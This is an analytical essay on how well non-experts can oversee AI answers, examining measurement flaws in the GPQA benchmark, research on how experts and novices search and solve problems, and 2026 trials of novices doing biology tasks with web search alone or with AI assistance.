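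Confidence ratings would help separate knowledge from luck. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) collected ratings from specialists who were trying to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The specialists were right only about 20% of the time, but this rose to about 80% when they thought a prediction was very feasible and fell to about 5% when they thought nobody could predict the result without running the experiment. They had a good sense of which results they could work out, which a physicist facing a chemistry question may lack. An overseer needs this sense almost as much as the right answer, because overseers who realise they are guessing can withhold approval.

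### Faulty questions

The specialists' score also depends on the quality of the questions, because a specialist who solves a problem correctly loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. The NYU author expected that up to about a third of all submitted questions contained mistakes, or up to 26% after allowing for mistakes specialists recognised as their own. These are upper limits because even people in the same subfield know different things, so some of the remaining disagreements must be specialists' errors that nobody identified.

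Faulty questions make the gap between specialists and non-experts look smaller than it is. Suppose a quarter of the questions had a wrong answer key and both groups matched it only by chance, scoring 25% on those questions. The specialists would then have needed about 78% on the sound questions to average 65% overall, and the non-experts 37% to average 34%. The gap on sound questions would be 41 points, ten more than on the whole set.

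### The Diamond filter

GPQA Diamond, the 198-question subset that developers mostly use to test their models, is meant to keep the good questions. A question qualifies if both specialists got it right, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake and could identify it. At least two of the three non-experts must also have got it wrong.

The specialists' part of this rule removes many faulty questions. Two people guessing at random would both match a wrong key only one time in 16, though specialists who shared the writer's misconception would do so more often. The NYU author estimates that between 74% and 100% of Diamond questions have an objectively correct answer, and suspects that the share is near the top of that range. According to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond*, the best models now match the key on about 95% of the questions. This fits the author's guess, though the author points out that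 a model can also get better at predicting question writers' mistakes.

GPQA's answer key is difficult for outsiders to check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* describes a search for errors in about 19,000 test questions, using only the pattern of different models' answers. The method flagged six of 165 GPQA questions. Weaker models tended to answer these almost at random, while stronger ones agreed on the same plausible option, which was not the one in the key. Either the key is wrong or the strong models chose an option that the question writer had designed to mislead non-experts. The auditors counted all the GPQA questions as correct because people outside the field could not reliably settle such cases, which is the same problem that non-expert overseers face.

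The non-experts' part of the rule relies on three attempts per question, which are too few to show how hard a question is, so luck decides many cases. If each non-expert has a 50% chance of getting a question right, the chance that all three get it wrong is 1/8, and the chance that exactly one gets it right is 3/8. Half of all such questions therefore pass as ones that "most non-experts got wrong". On the questions that pass, the three non-experts' recorded score averages 25%, which looks like blind guessing, although three new non-experts would average 50%.

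The same calculation works for easier and harder questions, if we assume that the three attempts are independent.

| Each non-expert's true chance of being right | Share of such questions that pass | Recorded score on those that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 84% | 17% |
| 34% | 73% | 20% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 75% | 16% | 30% |

Beth Barnes, who co-wrote the work on obfuscated arguments, describes a related problem with AI tests in The Transcript Desk's transcript. If researchers choose tasks because current models do badly on them, later models are likely to improve unusually fast on those tasks, partly because scores that were low by luck tend to rise on a second measurement (regression to the mean).

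The filter exaggerates the specialists' score too. In the extreme case where all the questions were equally hard, every specialist would have a 65% chance on each and every non-expert a 34% chance. Choosing questions that both specialists got right and most non-experts got wrong would then produce a subset with recorded scores of 100% and 20%. The recorded gap would be 80 points, but new participants would show the original 31. Real questions do differ in difficulty, so Diamond is probably harder for non-experts than the full set, but it isn't as hard as its validation record suggests.

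Readers therefore need to know which people a "human expert" score refers to. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) announced that o1 had exceeded the accuracy of people with PhDs on GPQA. Inspect Evals' *GPQA*, the documentation for a widely available version of the test, gives 65% for experts in its introduction and 69.7% next to its Diamond results, without explaining the difference. If 69.7% is the score of new specialists who took Diamond, it shows how far a score can fall when the people tested are not those whose answers were used to select the questions.

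An oversight experiment that relies on the original non-experts' scores may set its baseline too low. Suppose they scored 20% on the selected questions, and researchers assume that new judges would score the same without help. If the new judges score 34% with the help of a debate, the debate seems to have added 14 points, but in the extreme case above they would have scored 34% without it. The researchers can avoid this error by testing some of their own judges without the debate. They could also reduce the bias without recruiting anyone, by using two of the original non-experts' answers to select questions and only the third person's answers to measure their difficulty.

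### Four options and elimination

People taking a multiple-choice test can sometimes find the answer without solving the problem. *BenchMarker* (2026), a toolkit for finding flaws in such tests, gives an example with the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone who has not seen the question might pick the can because it is the only drink, and that shortcut is a flaw in the test. They might also pick it after noticing that the other three do not degrade and inferring that the question is about recycling, which takes some understanding.

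Specialists eliminate options as well. The one who admitted to a careless mistake on the physics question added that a solver could have skipped the calculation and checked which options met certain mathematical conditions, which is quick for anyone who knows the conditions. A non-expert might similarly rule out an option with the wrong units or an impossible size, so some of the non-experts' nine points above chance may come from the options themselves. Researchers could test this by showing new non-experts the four options without the question. If this new group also scored around 34%, half an hour with the question and the web would have contributed very little.

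Researchers could also remove the options and have people write their own answers. If the guessing correction is accurate, non-experts would get about 12% right. They might do worse, since seeing the right answer can remind them of it or give them something to look up. Sehwag and colleagues found that language models were less accurate when multiple-choice questions were made open-ended, but people may respond differently.

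Judges in debate experiments usually choose between two answers, which makes guessing more successful than it is with four. Someone who knows 12% of the answers and guesses the rest would score 34% with four options and 56% with two. A judge who scores 56% after a debate on such questions may therefore have learned nothing from it. The expected score without a debate could be lower than 56% if the experimenters always keep the most tempting wrong option.

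### The comparisons that GPQA's creators did not make

The failure of skilled generalists on GPQA's questions doesn't show whether the questions test reasoning or specific expertise. People who use GPQA disagree about what ability it tests. Vals AI describes its questions as requiring deep reasoning, while From the New World argues that GPQA must test highly specific expertise instead, because its makers chose questions that skilled generalists fail. But training in chemistry teaches people to reason about chemical problems as well as facts about chemicals, and generalists could fail because they lack either. GPQA's validation would have recorded both overseers who failed on the very dilute acid simply as non-experts with a wrong answer.

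The human scores show roughly how large the gap between experts and non-experts is, but not what it consists of, because the two groups differed in their whole training at once. Everyone seems to have had access to the web, and one specialist's comments link to an online encyclopaedia. The published descriptions mention no group that worked without the web, and none that was given a textbook, a sheet of the relevant facts, or days instead of minutes to answer.

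The non-experts scored 34% with web access, but nobody knows what they would have scored without it. A physicist can probably beat random guessing on chemistry questions from general knowledge. If general knowledge alone would have given the non-experts 30%, searching added only four points. Searching could even have added nothing if some people found a plausible page that supported the wrong option.

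Testing the specialists without web access would be just as useful. If they still scored about 65%, they must already know most of the necessary facts. If they fell to 45%, part of their advantage would be knowing what to look up and which sources to believe. The existing figures are compatible with either result.

The most direct way to study the knowledge gap would be to give people the relevant facts, and Sehwag and colleagues have already done this in a test of predicting experimental results. For each of 405 experiments, specialists wrote down the background knowledge needed to predict the result, and other specialists checked that these notes were necessary and sufficient. The human participants answered first with only a description of the experiment, then again with the notes.

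This design would need two changes to suit Google-proof questions. First, the participants should be non-experts. Those in *SciPredict* worked in the field of the question, so their second answers show how much a reminder helps a specialist. The same notes may help an outsider much more. Second, half of the participants should reconsider their answers without seeing the notes, because people may improve on a second attempt even without new facts. Researchers could base the notes on an existing version of GPQA that includes expert explanations, provided that they removed the reasoning and the answers.

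Cost may explain why few researchers do this. GPQA took around two hours of paid time per question and about $120,000 in total, not counting the author's salary. *SciPredict* cost $336,000 and took 7,380 hours of experts' time, or about 18 hours and $830 per experiment. Those figures cover everything from finding the papers to reviewing the questions, so the notes account for only part of them. A study of non-experts could also cut costs by using a sample of 100 questions instead of the whole set.

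Giving non-experts more time would be another useful comparison. In GPQA, *ample time* meant a little over half an hour per question on average. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human researchers at choosing experiments, paid 24 researchers to study the field of their task for 4 to 16 hours and write a short literature review before they began. They already had related research experience, and no group skipped the preparation, so the results do not show how much the reading helped. But it would be easy to do the same with non-experts. Thirty of them could each study one field for 16 hours and then try many questions in it. At GPQA's rate of about $100 an hour, the study time would cost $48,000.

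If 16 hours of reading closed most of the gap between non-experts' and specialists' scores, then the non-experts had lacked facts or methods that people can learn from books. If the reading barely raised their scores, that would be more reason to suspect that they lacked tacit skill, or at least methods that take much longer to learn.

### Clues from the three subjects

Differences in non-experts' scores between physics, chemistry and biology might offer some indirect evidence of what they lack. Some questions depend on many particular facts, such as how a certain enzyme behaves, while others follow from a few general laws. If non-experts did worst on questions that depend on particular facts, that would suggest a lack of knowledge. But particular facts are the easiest to find with a search engine, so non-experts with web access could do best on those questions even if they began with very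 few facts.

The specialists in *SciPredict* got 26% of the physics questions right, 23% of the biology questions and only 9% of the chemistry questions. Sehwag and colleagues see this as a sign that their questions depend on field-specific experimental knowledge and intuition. Because everyone in this group was a specialist, the figures show which experiments are hard to predict but are little evidence of what outsiders lack. Balachandran, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks*, found that AI models which reason at length also did worse on GPQA's chemistry and biology questions than on its physics questions, but people may not be weak in the same subjects as models.

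It would help to know what field each non-expert was trained in. A physicist who tries a chemistry question may be comfortable with the mathematics but not know the reactions, while a biologist who tries a physics question may have the opposite problem. A single score for "non-experts in chemistry" averages over people with different gaps. If physicists alone did nearly as well as chemists on questions that call for calculation, but much worse on those that depend on knowing a particular reaction, that would suggest they mainly lacked facts. Researchers could check this directly by giving them a fact sheet for the second set of questions.

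## How experts and novices search and solve problems

GPQA's published scores are based on the number of correct answers. They don't show which pages the non-experts opened, what they searched for or where their reasoning went wrong. Psychologists and information scientists have observed experts and novices in this kind of detail, though on much easier questions.

A non-expert who tries to answer a technical question by searching has to do roughly six things:

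1. Recognise what type of problem it is.
2. Name that type in words a search engine can match.
3. Find a page about it.
4. Judge whether the page is reliable and whether it applies to this case.
5. Combine the facts on the page with the details in the question.
6. Check whether the answer is plausible.

People move back and forth between these steps, and an expert may skip several. A mistake at the first step affects all the others, because someone who misidentifies the type of problem will search for the wrong thing and may well find an accurate page about it.

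### Recognising the type of problem

In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a semester of mechanics to group 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them. The participants had no pencil or paper, so they could not work out the solutions first.

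The undergraduates and the PhD students both made between eight and nine piles on average, and both produced nearly the same piles when they sorted a second time. But the undergraduates grouped problems that mentioned similar objects, such as blocks on inclined planes, while the PhD students grouped problems that the same physical law would solve, even when the objects had little in common. The PhD students spent 45 seconds per problem on the first sort and the undergraduates spent 30, perhaps because identifying the law takes more thought than noticing the objects.

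For a second study, Chi and colleagues prepared 20 problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. One novice put two of them under "conservation of energy" because they were worded in terms of energy, although the main principle in both was conservation of momentum. If he had searched for "conservation of energy", he would have found pages about the wrong law.

Novices seem to notice the important words in a problem but infer less from them than experts do. When eight experts and eight novices circled the words that helped them judge how difficult each problem was, the experts circled fewer words, nearly all of which the novices had also circled. From a phrase about something that starts and later stops, a physicist inferred that the problem compared a "before" with an "after", which suggested a conservation law. The novices almost never mentioned inferred features of this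 kind.

These were small groups, and later results have been mixed. Wolf, Dougherty and Kortemeyer report in *Differentiating expert and novice cognitive structures* that attempts to repeat the sorting study often fail because the choice of problems strongly affects whether sorting can tell experts from novices. Mason and Singh tried the task with three introductory classes in *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* and got results that contrast with the original ones. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre found in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices* that surface similarities affected experts too, making them worse at judging which problems had similar solutions. Experts and novices probably differ in degree, and the difference should be largest on problems whose wording suggests the wrong law.

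### Working forward and backward

Chi and colleagues also asked two physicists and two students to think aloud about how they would approach the 20 problems. Both students had earned an A in a basic mechanics course. In one problem, a block falls onto a spring and the solver must find the spring's maximum compression.

One of the physicists suspected that conservation of energy applied as soon as she read that the block fell from a height. She read on, confirmed that no energy would be lost to friction, and equated the block's potential energy at the top with the energy of the compressed spring at the bottom. One of the students thought of formulas for the block's weight and the force of a spring, and set them equal because both contained a force.

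Some invented numbers show how far apart the two methods are. Suppose a 1 kg block falls from 1 metre above a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre, and gravity is 9.8 m/s². Write x for the greatest compression in metres. The student's method gives

1,000x = 9.8, so x ≈ 0.01

In the physicist's method, the block falls 1 + x metres in total, and the energy in the spring is half the stiffness times x²:

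9.8(1 + x) = 500x², so x ≈ 0.15

The right answer is 15 centimetres, and the student would get 1 centimetre. Both of his formulas are correct, but setting them equal finds the point where the spring's push balances the block's weight, and the falling block is still moving when it gets there.

The student was doing something close to what psychologists call working backward, which means starting from the quantity the question asks for, picking an equation that contains it, and then looking for whatever else that equation needs. Working forward means starting from what the question gives and deriving new quantities until the answer appears. *Models of competence in solving physics problems* (Larkin, McDermott and colleagues, 1980) describes two computer programs that solved problems the way more and less competent people do. The programs differed mainly in how they chose principles and how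 automatically they applied each one. They accounted well for the order in which people used principles on problems about motion and forces.

Chi and colleagues connect working forward with recognising the type of problem. An expert who has identified an energy problem already knows the general form of the equation, so the choice of equation depends less on the unknown. A non-expert with a search engine tends to work backward from the unknown, because it is the easiest thing to search for. The engineer in the earlier example would work backward by looking up a formula for pH.

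### Finding the words for a search

*Characterizing the Influence of Domain Expertise on Web Search Behavior* (White, Dumais and Teevan, 2009) compared records of real searches by experts and non-experts in medicine, finance, law and computer science. The two groups used different vocabulary, chose different websites and clicked on results at different rates, according to a summary in *The Impact of Technical Domain Expertise on Search Behavior and Task Outcome* (Kiseleva, Montes García and colleagues, 2015). White and colleagues counted people as experts if they had visited certain specialist websites, so some of the difference in websites may come from that definition. Search records also can't show directly whether anyone found the right answer.

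Duggan and Payne (2008) found that people who knew more about a topic typed shorter queries, spent less time on each page and gave up on a line of inquiry sooner. Their queries were probably shorter partly because a technical term can replace a description. A chemist can type "charge balance", while someone who has never heard the term has to describe the whole problem and hope that a page describes it in the same way. Giving up sooner also helps when time is short, because a person who needs ten minutes to see that a page is useless can get through only three such pages in half an hour.

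A non-expert who receives a list of search terms may still use it less well than a specialist would. *Exploiting knowledge in the head and knowledge in the social web* compared an ordinary search system with one in which other users had tagged the pages with keywords. Experts found more specialised information than novices because they came up with more keywords of their own. Both groups could see the tags, but experts got more out of them because they were better at interpreting them.

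All of these people searched before search engines began placing AI-written answers above the results. Today a non-expert can paste in a whole question without naming its type. This helps only if the AI identifies the type correctly, and someone who couldn't identify it themselves would have difficulty noticing a mistake.

### Judging the pages

Kiseleva and colleagues gave 29 people with programming experience a set of questions about Java and JavaScript, such as "Can you override a static method in Java?" Each question came with a ready-made query and ten search results in random order, so the participants did not choose their own search terms. They submitted the page they thought answered the question. Beforehand, they had taken a test without a search engine to measure how well they knew each language.

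People who had done better on the test chose correct pages more often. Everyone favoured results near the top, even though the order was random, but people with low scores favoured them more strongly. But some people with very low scores in Java still chose many correct pages. Kiseleva and colleagues suggest that these people could recognise an answer they could not have produced, which an overseer also needs to be able to do.

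This was an easy test, however. On average, five of the ten results supported the right answer, so a person who picked a result at random would have been right about half the time. Some of the better programmers may have already known the answers and only had to find a page that confirmed them. A Google-proof question may have no page that states its answer, and then the reader has to decide whether a general page applies to a particular case.

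Searchers must also judge whether a page is reliable. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched ten historians with PhDs, ten professional fact checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. One task compared articles about bullying from two organisations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has 64,000 members and publishes the field's leading journal. The American College of Pediatricians has a few hundred members and broke away from the Academy in 2002 over adoption by same-sex couples. Participants had up to five minutes for each site and could look anywhere online.

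Every fact checker judged the Academy more reliable. Many historians could not decide, and 60% of students chose the College. The fact checkers left the College's page after 32 seconds on average, usually to find out what other sources said about the organisation. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading, because the reader opens new tabs beside the first one instead of continuing down the page. Two historians and nine students never left the page. Seven of the ten historians commented on the article's list of references, and most took it as a sign that the site was trustworthy.

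In another task, participants had to find out who was behind a website about the minimum wage. One historian searched for the site's name with a space in the wrong place and no other terms, and got a page of results from the organisation she was investigating. She added the word "conservative", got nothing useful, and went back to reading the site. All ten fact checkers traced the site to a public relations firm that lobbies for restaurants and hotels, but only six historians and 40% of the students did.

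The fact checkers had no special training in medicine or economics. They were good at searching, a skill that *Domain-specific information retrieval* (2026) treats as separate from subject knowledge. Some of the non-experts' errors on GPQA could therefore come from poor search technique, and a short course might correct those. The historians show that a doctorate doesn't guarantee good search technique, even in a profession that evaluates sources.

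People who read laterally learn who wrote a page and what others think of the writer. That is often enough for a political website, but it would not have helped the student with the spring. A page that gives the formula for the force of a spring may come from an excellent university and still be the wrong page for the problem. In Collins's study of gravitational-wave physicists, the physicist from another field also read laterally by looking up the paper's author, and found no obvious warning signs.

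### Feeling sure after a search

Someone who has used the wrong page can still recover by noticing that the answer is implausible. The student's formula for the compression of the spring leaves out the height of the fall, so it implies that a block dropped from ten metres would compress the spring no further than one dropped from ten centimetres. People can see that this is wrong without having taken a physics course, but only if they stop to check whether the answer makes sense.

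Searching may make people less inclined to ask. The psychologist Fisher describes nine experiments he published with Goddu and Keil in 2015. Half the participants looked up the answers to questions such as how a zipper works, and the other half received the same answers without searching. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without outside help, and those who had searched rated themselves higher. They did so even when their searches had found nothing helpful. Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the same inflated confidence in four more experiments.

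In *Information without knowledge*, Fisher, Smiley and Grillo had people study for a quiz either by searching or by reading the same information directly. Across five experiments, the searchers did worse on the quiz but were at least as confident that they had mastered the material.

If this carries over to oversight, half an hour of fruitless searching could leave a non-expert more confident in a wrong verdict than they were at the start. But the participants rated their own ability to explain things and weren't asked to judge someone else's answer. A long search on a very hard question might instead teach people how little they understand. Researchers could test this by asking non-experts to judge an AI's answers with and without the web, and comparing how often they are both confident and wrong.

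### When a missing category looks like a missing fact

If the student with the spring had been allowed to search, he would probably have looked up the force of a spring, found the formula he already knew, and reached the same wrong answer. A researcher who went through his browsing history would see that he never opened a page about the energy stored in a spring, and might conclude that he didn't know the formula for it. If the researcher then gave him that formula, the student might well solve the problem, which would seem to confirm the diagnosis.

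But the sheet would also have told him that this was an energy problem. He may have known the formula and never thought of using it. Chi and colleagues saw a similar gap when they gave two experts and two novices three minutes to say everything they could about problems with inclined planes. One novice talked about the angle, the mass of the block and the friction, and mentioned conservation of energy only at the end, without presenting it as a way to solve anything. Neither novice stated an explicit method. The experts presented the laws as methods and said when some of them applied. A novice can evidently know the name of a law without connecting it to the problems it solves, though four people are too few to show how common this is.

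A fact sheet can therefore make the knowledge gap look larger than it is, because the specialist who chose the facts has already classified the problem. A researcher could correct for this by first asking the non-experts about each fact. If someone can give the formula for the energy in a spring but fails the problem, they lacked something other than the formula. The researcher could also add formulas for forces and momentum to the sheet as decoys, which is a smaller version of the earlier comparison between a short sheet and a thick textbook.

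## Trials of novices with web search alone and with AI

In February 2026, two research teams published trials comparing novices who tackled difficult biology with only a web browser to novices who also had AI models. Both teams tested whether AI makes it easier for untrained people to misuse biology. The web-only groups served as baselines, but their results also show how non-experts with search do on much harder material than mechanics problems or questions about Java. One team used written questions and computer tasks, while the other had participants work in a laboratory for eight weeks.

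### A test written to defeat search

Some of the written questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and its collaborators published in 2025. The test covers troubleshooting of laboratory work in virology. Ho and Berg (2025) explain in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that the writers meant the answers to be impossible to find on the internet, and that the questions often rely explicitly on tacit knowledge. The test is Google-proof like GPQA, but it is aimed at the practical know-how of laboratory workers.

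Virologists with web access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own sub-areas. GPQA's specialists scored 65%, but the virologists' test was marked much more strictly. According to Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question offers four to ten statements and is marked right only if the person selects every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone who tossed a coin for each statement would get a four-statement question right one time in 16 and a ten-statement question right one time in 1,024.

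The low score also makes it harder to be sure that the answer key is correct. Virology experts wrote and reviewed the questions, but unlike on GPQA Diamond, most of the specialists' answers differ from the key. Faults in the questions could explain some of those differences.

### Novices on written questions

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, used this test and seven other sets of biology tasks. One cohort of ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, worked through the question sets over two months, alternating between using the web alone and using the web with AI. The other cohort was 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program, each of whom typically did one long computer task under one of the two conditions.

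Alternating the conditions prevents one group from being more able than the other, which is a real risk with only ten people. Ten is still a small sample, however many questions they answer. Most of them also lacked the scientific training that GPQA's non-experts had, so they may have failed virology questions because they didn't know basic biology.

In the web-only condition, participants could use any source except a language model, and they searched through Google's "Web" tab, which leaves out AI-written summaries. In the AI condition, they could use several leading models of mid-2025, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and compare their answers. Participants had up to an hour and a half for each virology question and up to 13 hours for the longest task. GPQA's non-experts spent far less time per question but could earn bonuses. Most participants on the written tasks here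 were paid only an hourly wage, which gave them little reason to cheat but also less reason to persist.

After statistical adjustment, novices were right about 5% of the time with the web and over 17% of the time with AI. This appears in the abstract as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, so an accuracy of 5% is one right answer for every 19 wrong ones, or odds of about 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, or an accuracy of 18%. AI therefore made novices about three and a half times as accurate. The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of accuracies grows as the starting accuracy rises. From 50%, for example, the same odds ratio would raise accuracy to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

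On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with web search alone and 27.7% with AI. Two people attempted each of 60 questions. If the attempts were split evenly between the conditions, web-only novices got about three questions right and AI-assisted novices got about seventeen. The difference is unlikely to be luck, but the 5.1% is a rough figure.

The all-or-nothing marking also makes the groups look further apart than they would if each statement were marked separately. If every question has six statements, and a person judges each one independently with the same chance of being right, that chance is the sixth root of the score.

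| | Whole question right | Single statement right (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Coin tossing | 1.6% | 50% |
| Novices with the web | 5.1% | 61% |
| Virologists with the web | 22.2% | 78% |
| Novices with AI | 27.7% | 81% |

An overseer who checks an AI's answer claim by claim is doing something similar to judging single statements. By this estimate, an untrained person with a search engine and 90 minutes judged single statements somewhat better than chance. The exact figures depend on the number of statements and on whether a person's mistakes tend to cluster in the same questions.

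Participants recorded their best guess every half hour. Web-only scores stayed largely flat, while scores with AI rose on most tests, so lack of time was probably not what held the web-only novices back. They also weren't good at noticing when they were wrong. When they reported 100% confidence, they scored about 35% on average, and AI-assisted novices who were equally sure scored about 45%.

### Better than experts and worse than the AI

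AI-assisted novices beat experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang, Knight and colleagues had expert scores. On a test about human pathogens, AI-assisted novices scored 41.3%, against 31.0% for experts and 10.4% for novices with web search alone. Experts did better on the fourth test, in molecular biology, scoring 32.5% against 25.3%. The comparison favours the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

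On most of the tests, though, the best model alone outscored the novices who used AI. It scored 49.2% on the molecular biology questions, about twice the assisted novices' score, and 60.5% on a test of general research skills, where they scored 42.2%. A novice who copied the best model's answer to every question would have beaten the actual participants without judging whether any answer was right.

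A simple formula gives an idea of how many good answers went to waste. Let m be the share of the model's answers that are right, k the share of those right answers that the person keeps, and c the share of wrong ones that the person manages to correct. Then

score = m × k + (1 − m) × c

On the molecular biology test, m is 0.492 and the novices scored 0.253, so they kept at most about 51% of the right answers, and fewer if they corrected any wrong ones. On the test of general research skills, the same calculation gives a maximum of 70%.

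The formula assumes that the novices received the same answers that the best model gave the researchers, but often they probably didn't. They may have asked about only part of a question or relied on a weaker model. Because they had several models available, they also had to decide which answer to believe when the answers differed, as a judge does in a debate, but without hearing arguments for each side. About 83% of the AI users tried to verify a model's output at least once, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models. So the novices fell short partly because they failed to get good answers from the models and partly because they failed to recognise good answers when they got them.

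Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher, as one would expect when the AI knows more than they do. But a total score doesn't show whether someone always defers or checks carefully. An oversight researcher would instead want to know how often people accepted right answers and how often they rejected wrong ones. The team's software logged the participants' queries, so it may be possible to work out both from existing records.

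The exception was a set of 18 short questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects, on which assisted novices scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. The novices may really have improved on the model, but only one person attempted each question, and a few participants found some of the questions posted online.

### Facts, reasoning and finished answers in one package

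A chatbot that helps with a virology question may supply a missing fact, explain how the facts fit together, or just name the correct statements. Neither trial separates novices' gaps in knowledge from their gaps in reasoning, so the 22.6 points that AI added over web search alone on the virology test could reflect either or both. The same is true of any gain in the laboratory trial.

When asked which form of help had been most useful, 35% of participants named explanations of concepts and 25% named finding information. But about 80% had asked a model for a direct answer to a key question at least once, and a person can copy a direct answer without learning any facts or following any reasoning.

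One of the long computer tasks unintentionally came closer to testing for missing knowledge. The researchers gave everyone the published paper on which the task was based and two hours to study it. This was the only task on which AI gave no advantage. The web-only group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference well within chance. Zhang, Knight and colleagues suspect that handing out the paper meant the task tested reading the right literature rather than finding it. If so, much of AI's help on the other tasks was in finding sources that novices could not find themselves because they did not know what to search for.

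It is weak evidence, because it comes from one task and about 15 people, all with technical training, and the instructions accidentally left out a required section. A research paper also explains methods as well as giving facts. People who already had the paper may also have gained less from AI because the models did not have it and had to look for the literature themselves. The test would be worth repeating on the virology questions, with a relevant source given to only half of the novices.

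### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people do laboratory work as well as answer questions about it. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience, and randomly assigned them to use the web alone or the web and AI. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before learning their group.

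The participants received goals and a stocked laboratory but no instructions, so they had to work out for themselves what to do and which materials to use. They could try as often as they liked. The researchers blocked AI tools on the web-only group's devices and network. Both groups could read online forums but not post to them, so nobody could ask an expert. Assessors who did not know which group a sample came from decided whether it met the standard.

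The main measure was whether a person completed three core tasks that together model the production of a virus. The trial used a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the web alone (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to the AI group would occur about three times in four.

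In *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, summarizes the results by task.

| | Web only | Web and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting (warm-up) | 78% | 82% |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 7% | 10% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In an analysis planned after the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and people. They estimated that AI would make success on a typical task of this sort 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore have reduced success by about a quarter or more than doubled it, but a modest benefit is most likely.

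More than half of the web-only group learned to keep cells alive to the required standard, which is better than one might expect from people without a teacher. Only people who had succeeded at cell culture could attempt virus production, and 12% of the group succeeded at virus production. If success at cloning had been unrelated to success at the other two core tasks, about 2% would have completed all three, but 6.6% did. Success was therefore clustered in a few individuals, who were evidently much better than others at learning from the web. In an exploratory analysis of cell culture, web users with higher nonverbal reasoning scores were more likely to succeed, while earlier biology experience did not predict success.

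### Why AI made so little difference

Some of what the novices reported is consistent with the idea that they lacked tacit skill, which a chatbot can't convey in text. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone work conveys things such as sterile technique and the look of healthy cells better than text does. Polanyi held a similar view about learning to read X-rays.

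But the results by task don't fit so well. Biologists usually learn cell culture from a mentor, and Hong and colleagues say people expected it to be difficult for novices because it depends on tacit skill. It turned out easier than expected, and AI seemed to help most with it. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a difference unlikely to arise by chance. Cloning, the one task on which the AI group did slightly worse, begins with choosing the correct materials from a long list, which depends on knowledge and reasoning that can be written down.

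The models often recommended the wrong materials to novices who did not know which ones they needed. Although the AI group submitted its first requests sooner, it arrived at correct requests no faster than the web-only group. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' conversations with the models, found frequent incorrect advice, and concluded that tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. They also report that 2026 models give more accurate advice.

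Every wrong recommendation that a participant followed was also a failure of oversight. Participants had a search engine, a practical reason to check and far more time than GPQA's non-experts, yet many still acted on bad advice. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the web-only group became more convinced that it would have helped. The users apparently learned from experience that the models were unreliable, but not always which answers to distrust.

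Participants may also not have used the models well. Some hardly used them, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph could help a model identify what had gone wrong. One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation group METR (2026), points out that such a trial measures a model's ability and its users' skill together, so it may understate how much the model could help a practised user. However, people who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not clearly more successful at cell culture. This doesn't rule out a benefit from greater use, since people who were struggling may have turned to AI most often.

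Finally, the trial was too small for such a difficult workflow. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% with the web and 40% with AI. With a true rate near 6.6%, they had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, equivalent to a rise to about 12%. Two more successes in the AI group would have given it the higher completion rate.

The trial doesn't isolate tacit skill, because both groups had to discover the method and one group had an AI whose advice was often wrong. To isolate it, the researchers would have needed a group with correct written instructions for every task.

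### Whether written know-how is still tacit

Language models have outscored virologists on the virology test. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on questions in their own specialities as early as 2025. Reflection AI later ran 13 models with publicly available weights on the 107 text-only questions in a 2026 version of the test. The best model scored 56.4%, compared with 21.1% for experts.

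One could argue that these questions never tested tacit knowledge, since someone had to write down the problem and the right answer. On this view, the test covers know-how that was previously unwritten or scattered through forum posts and methods sections, and the models' scores confirm that text contains enough to recover it. A non-expert without that know-how therefore has a knowledge gap, but a search engine does little to close it.

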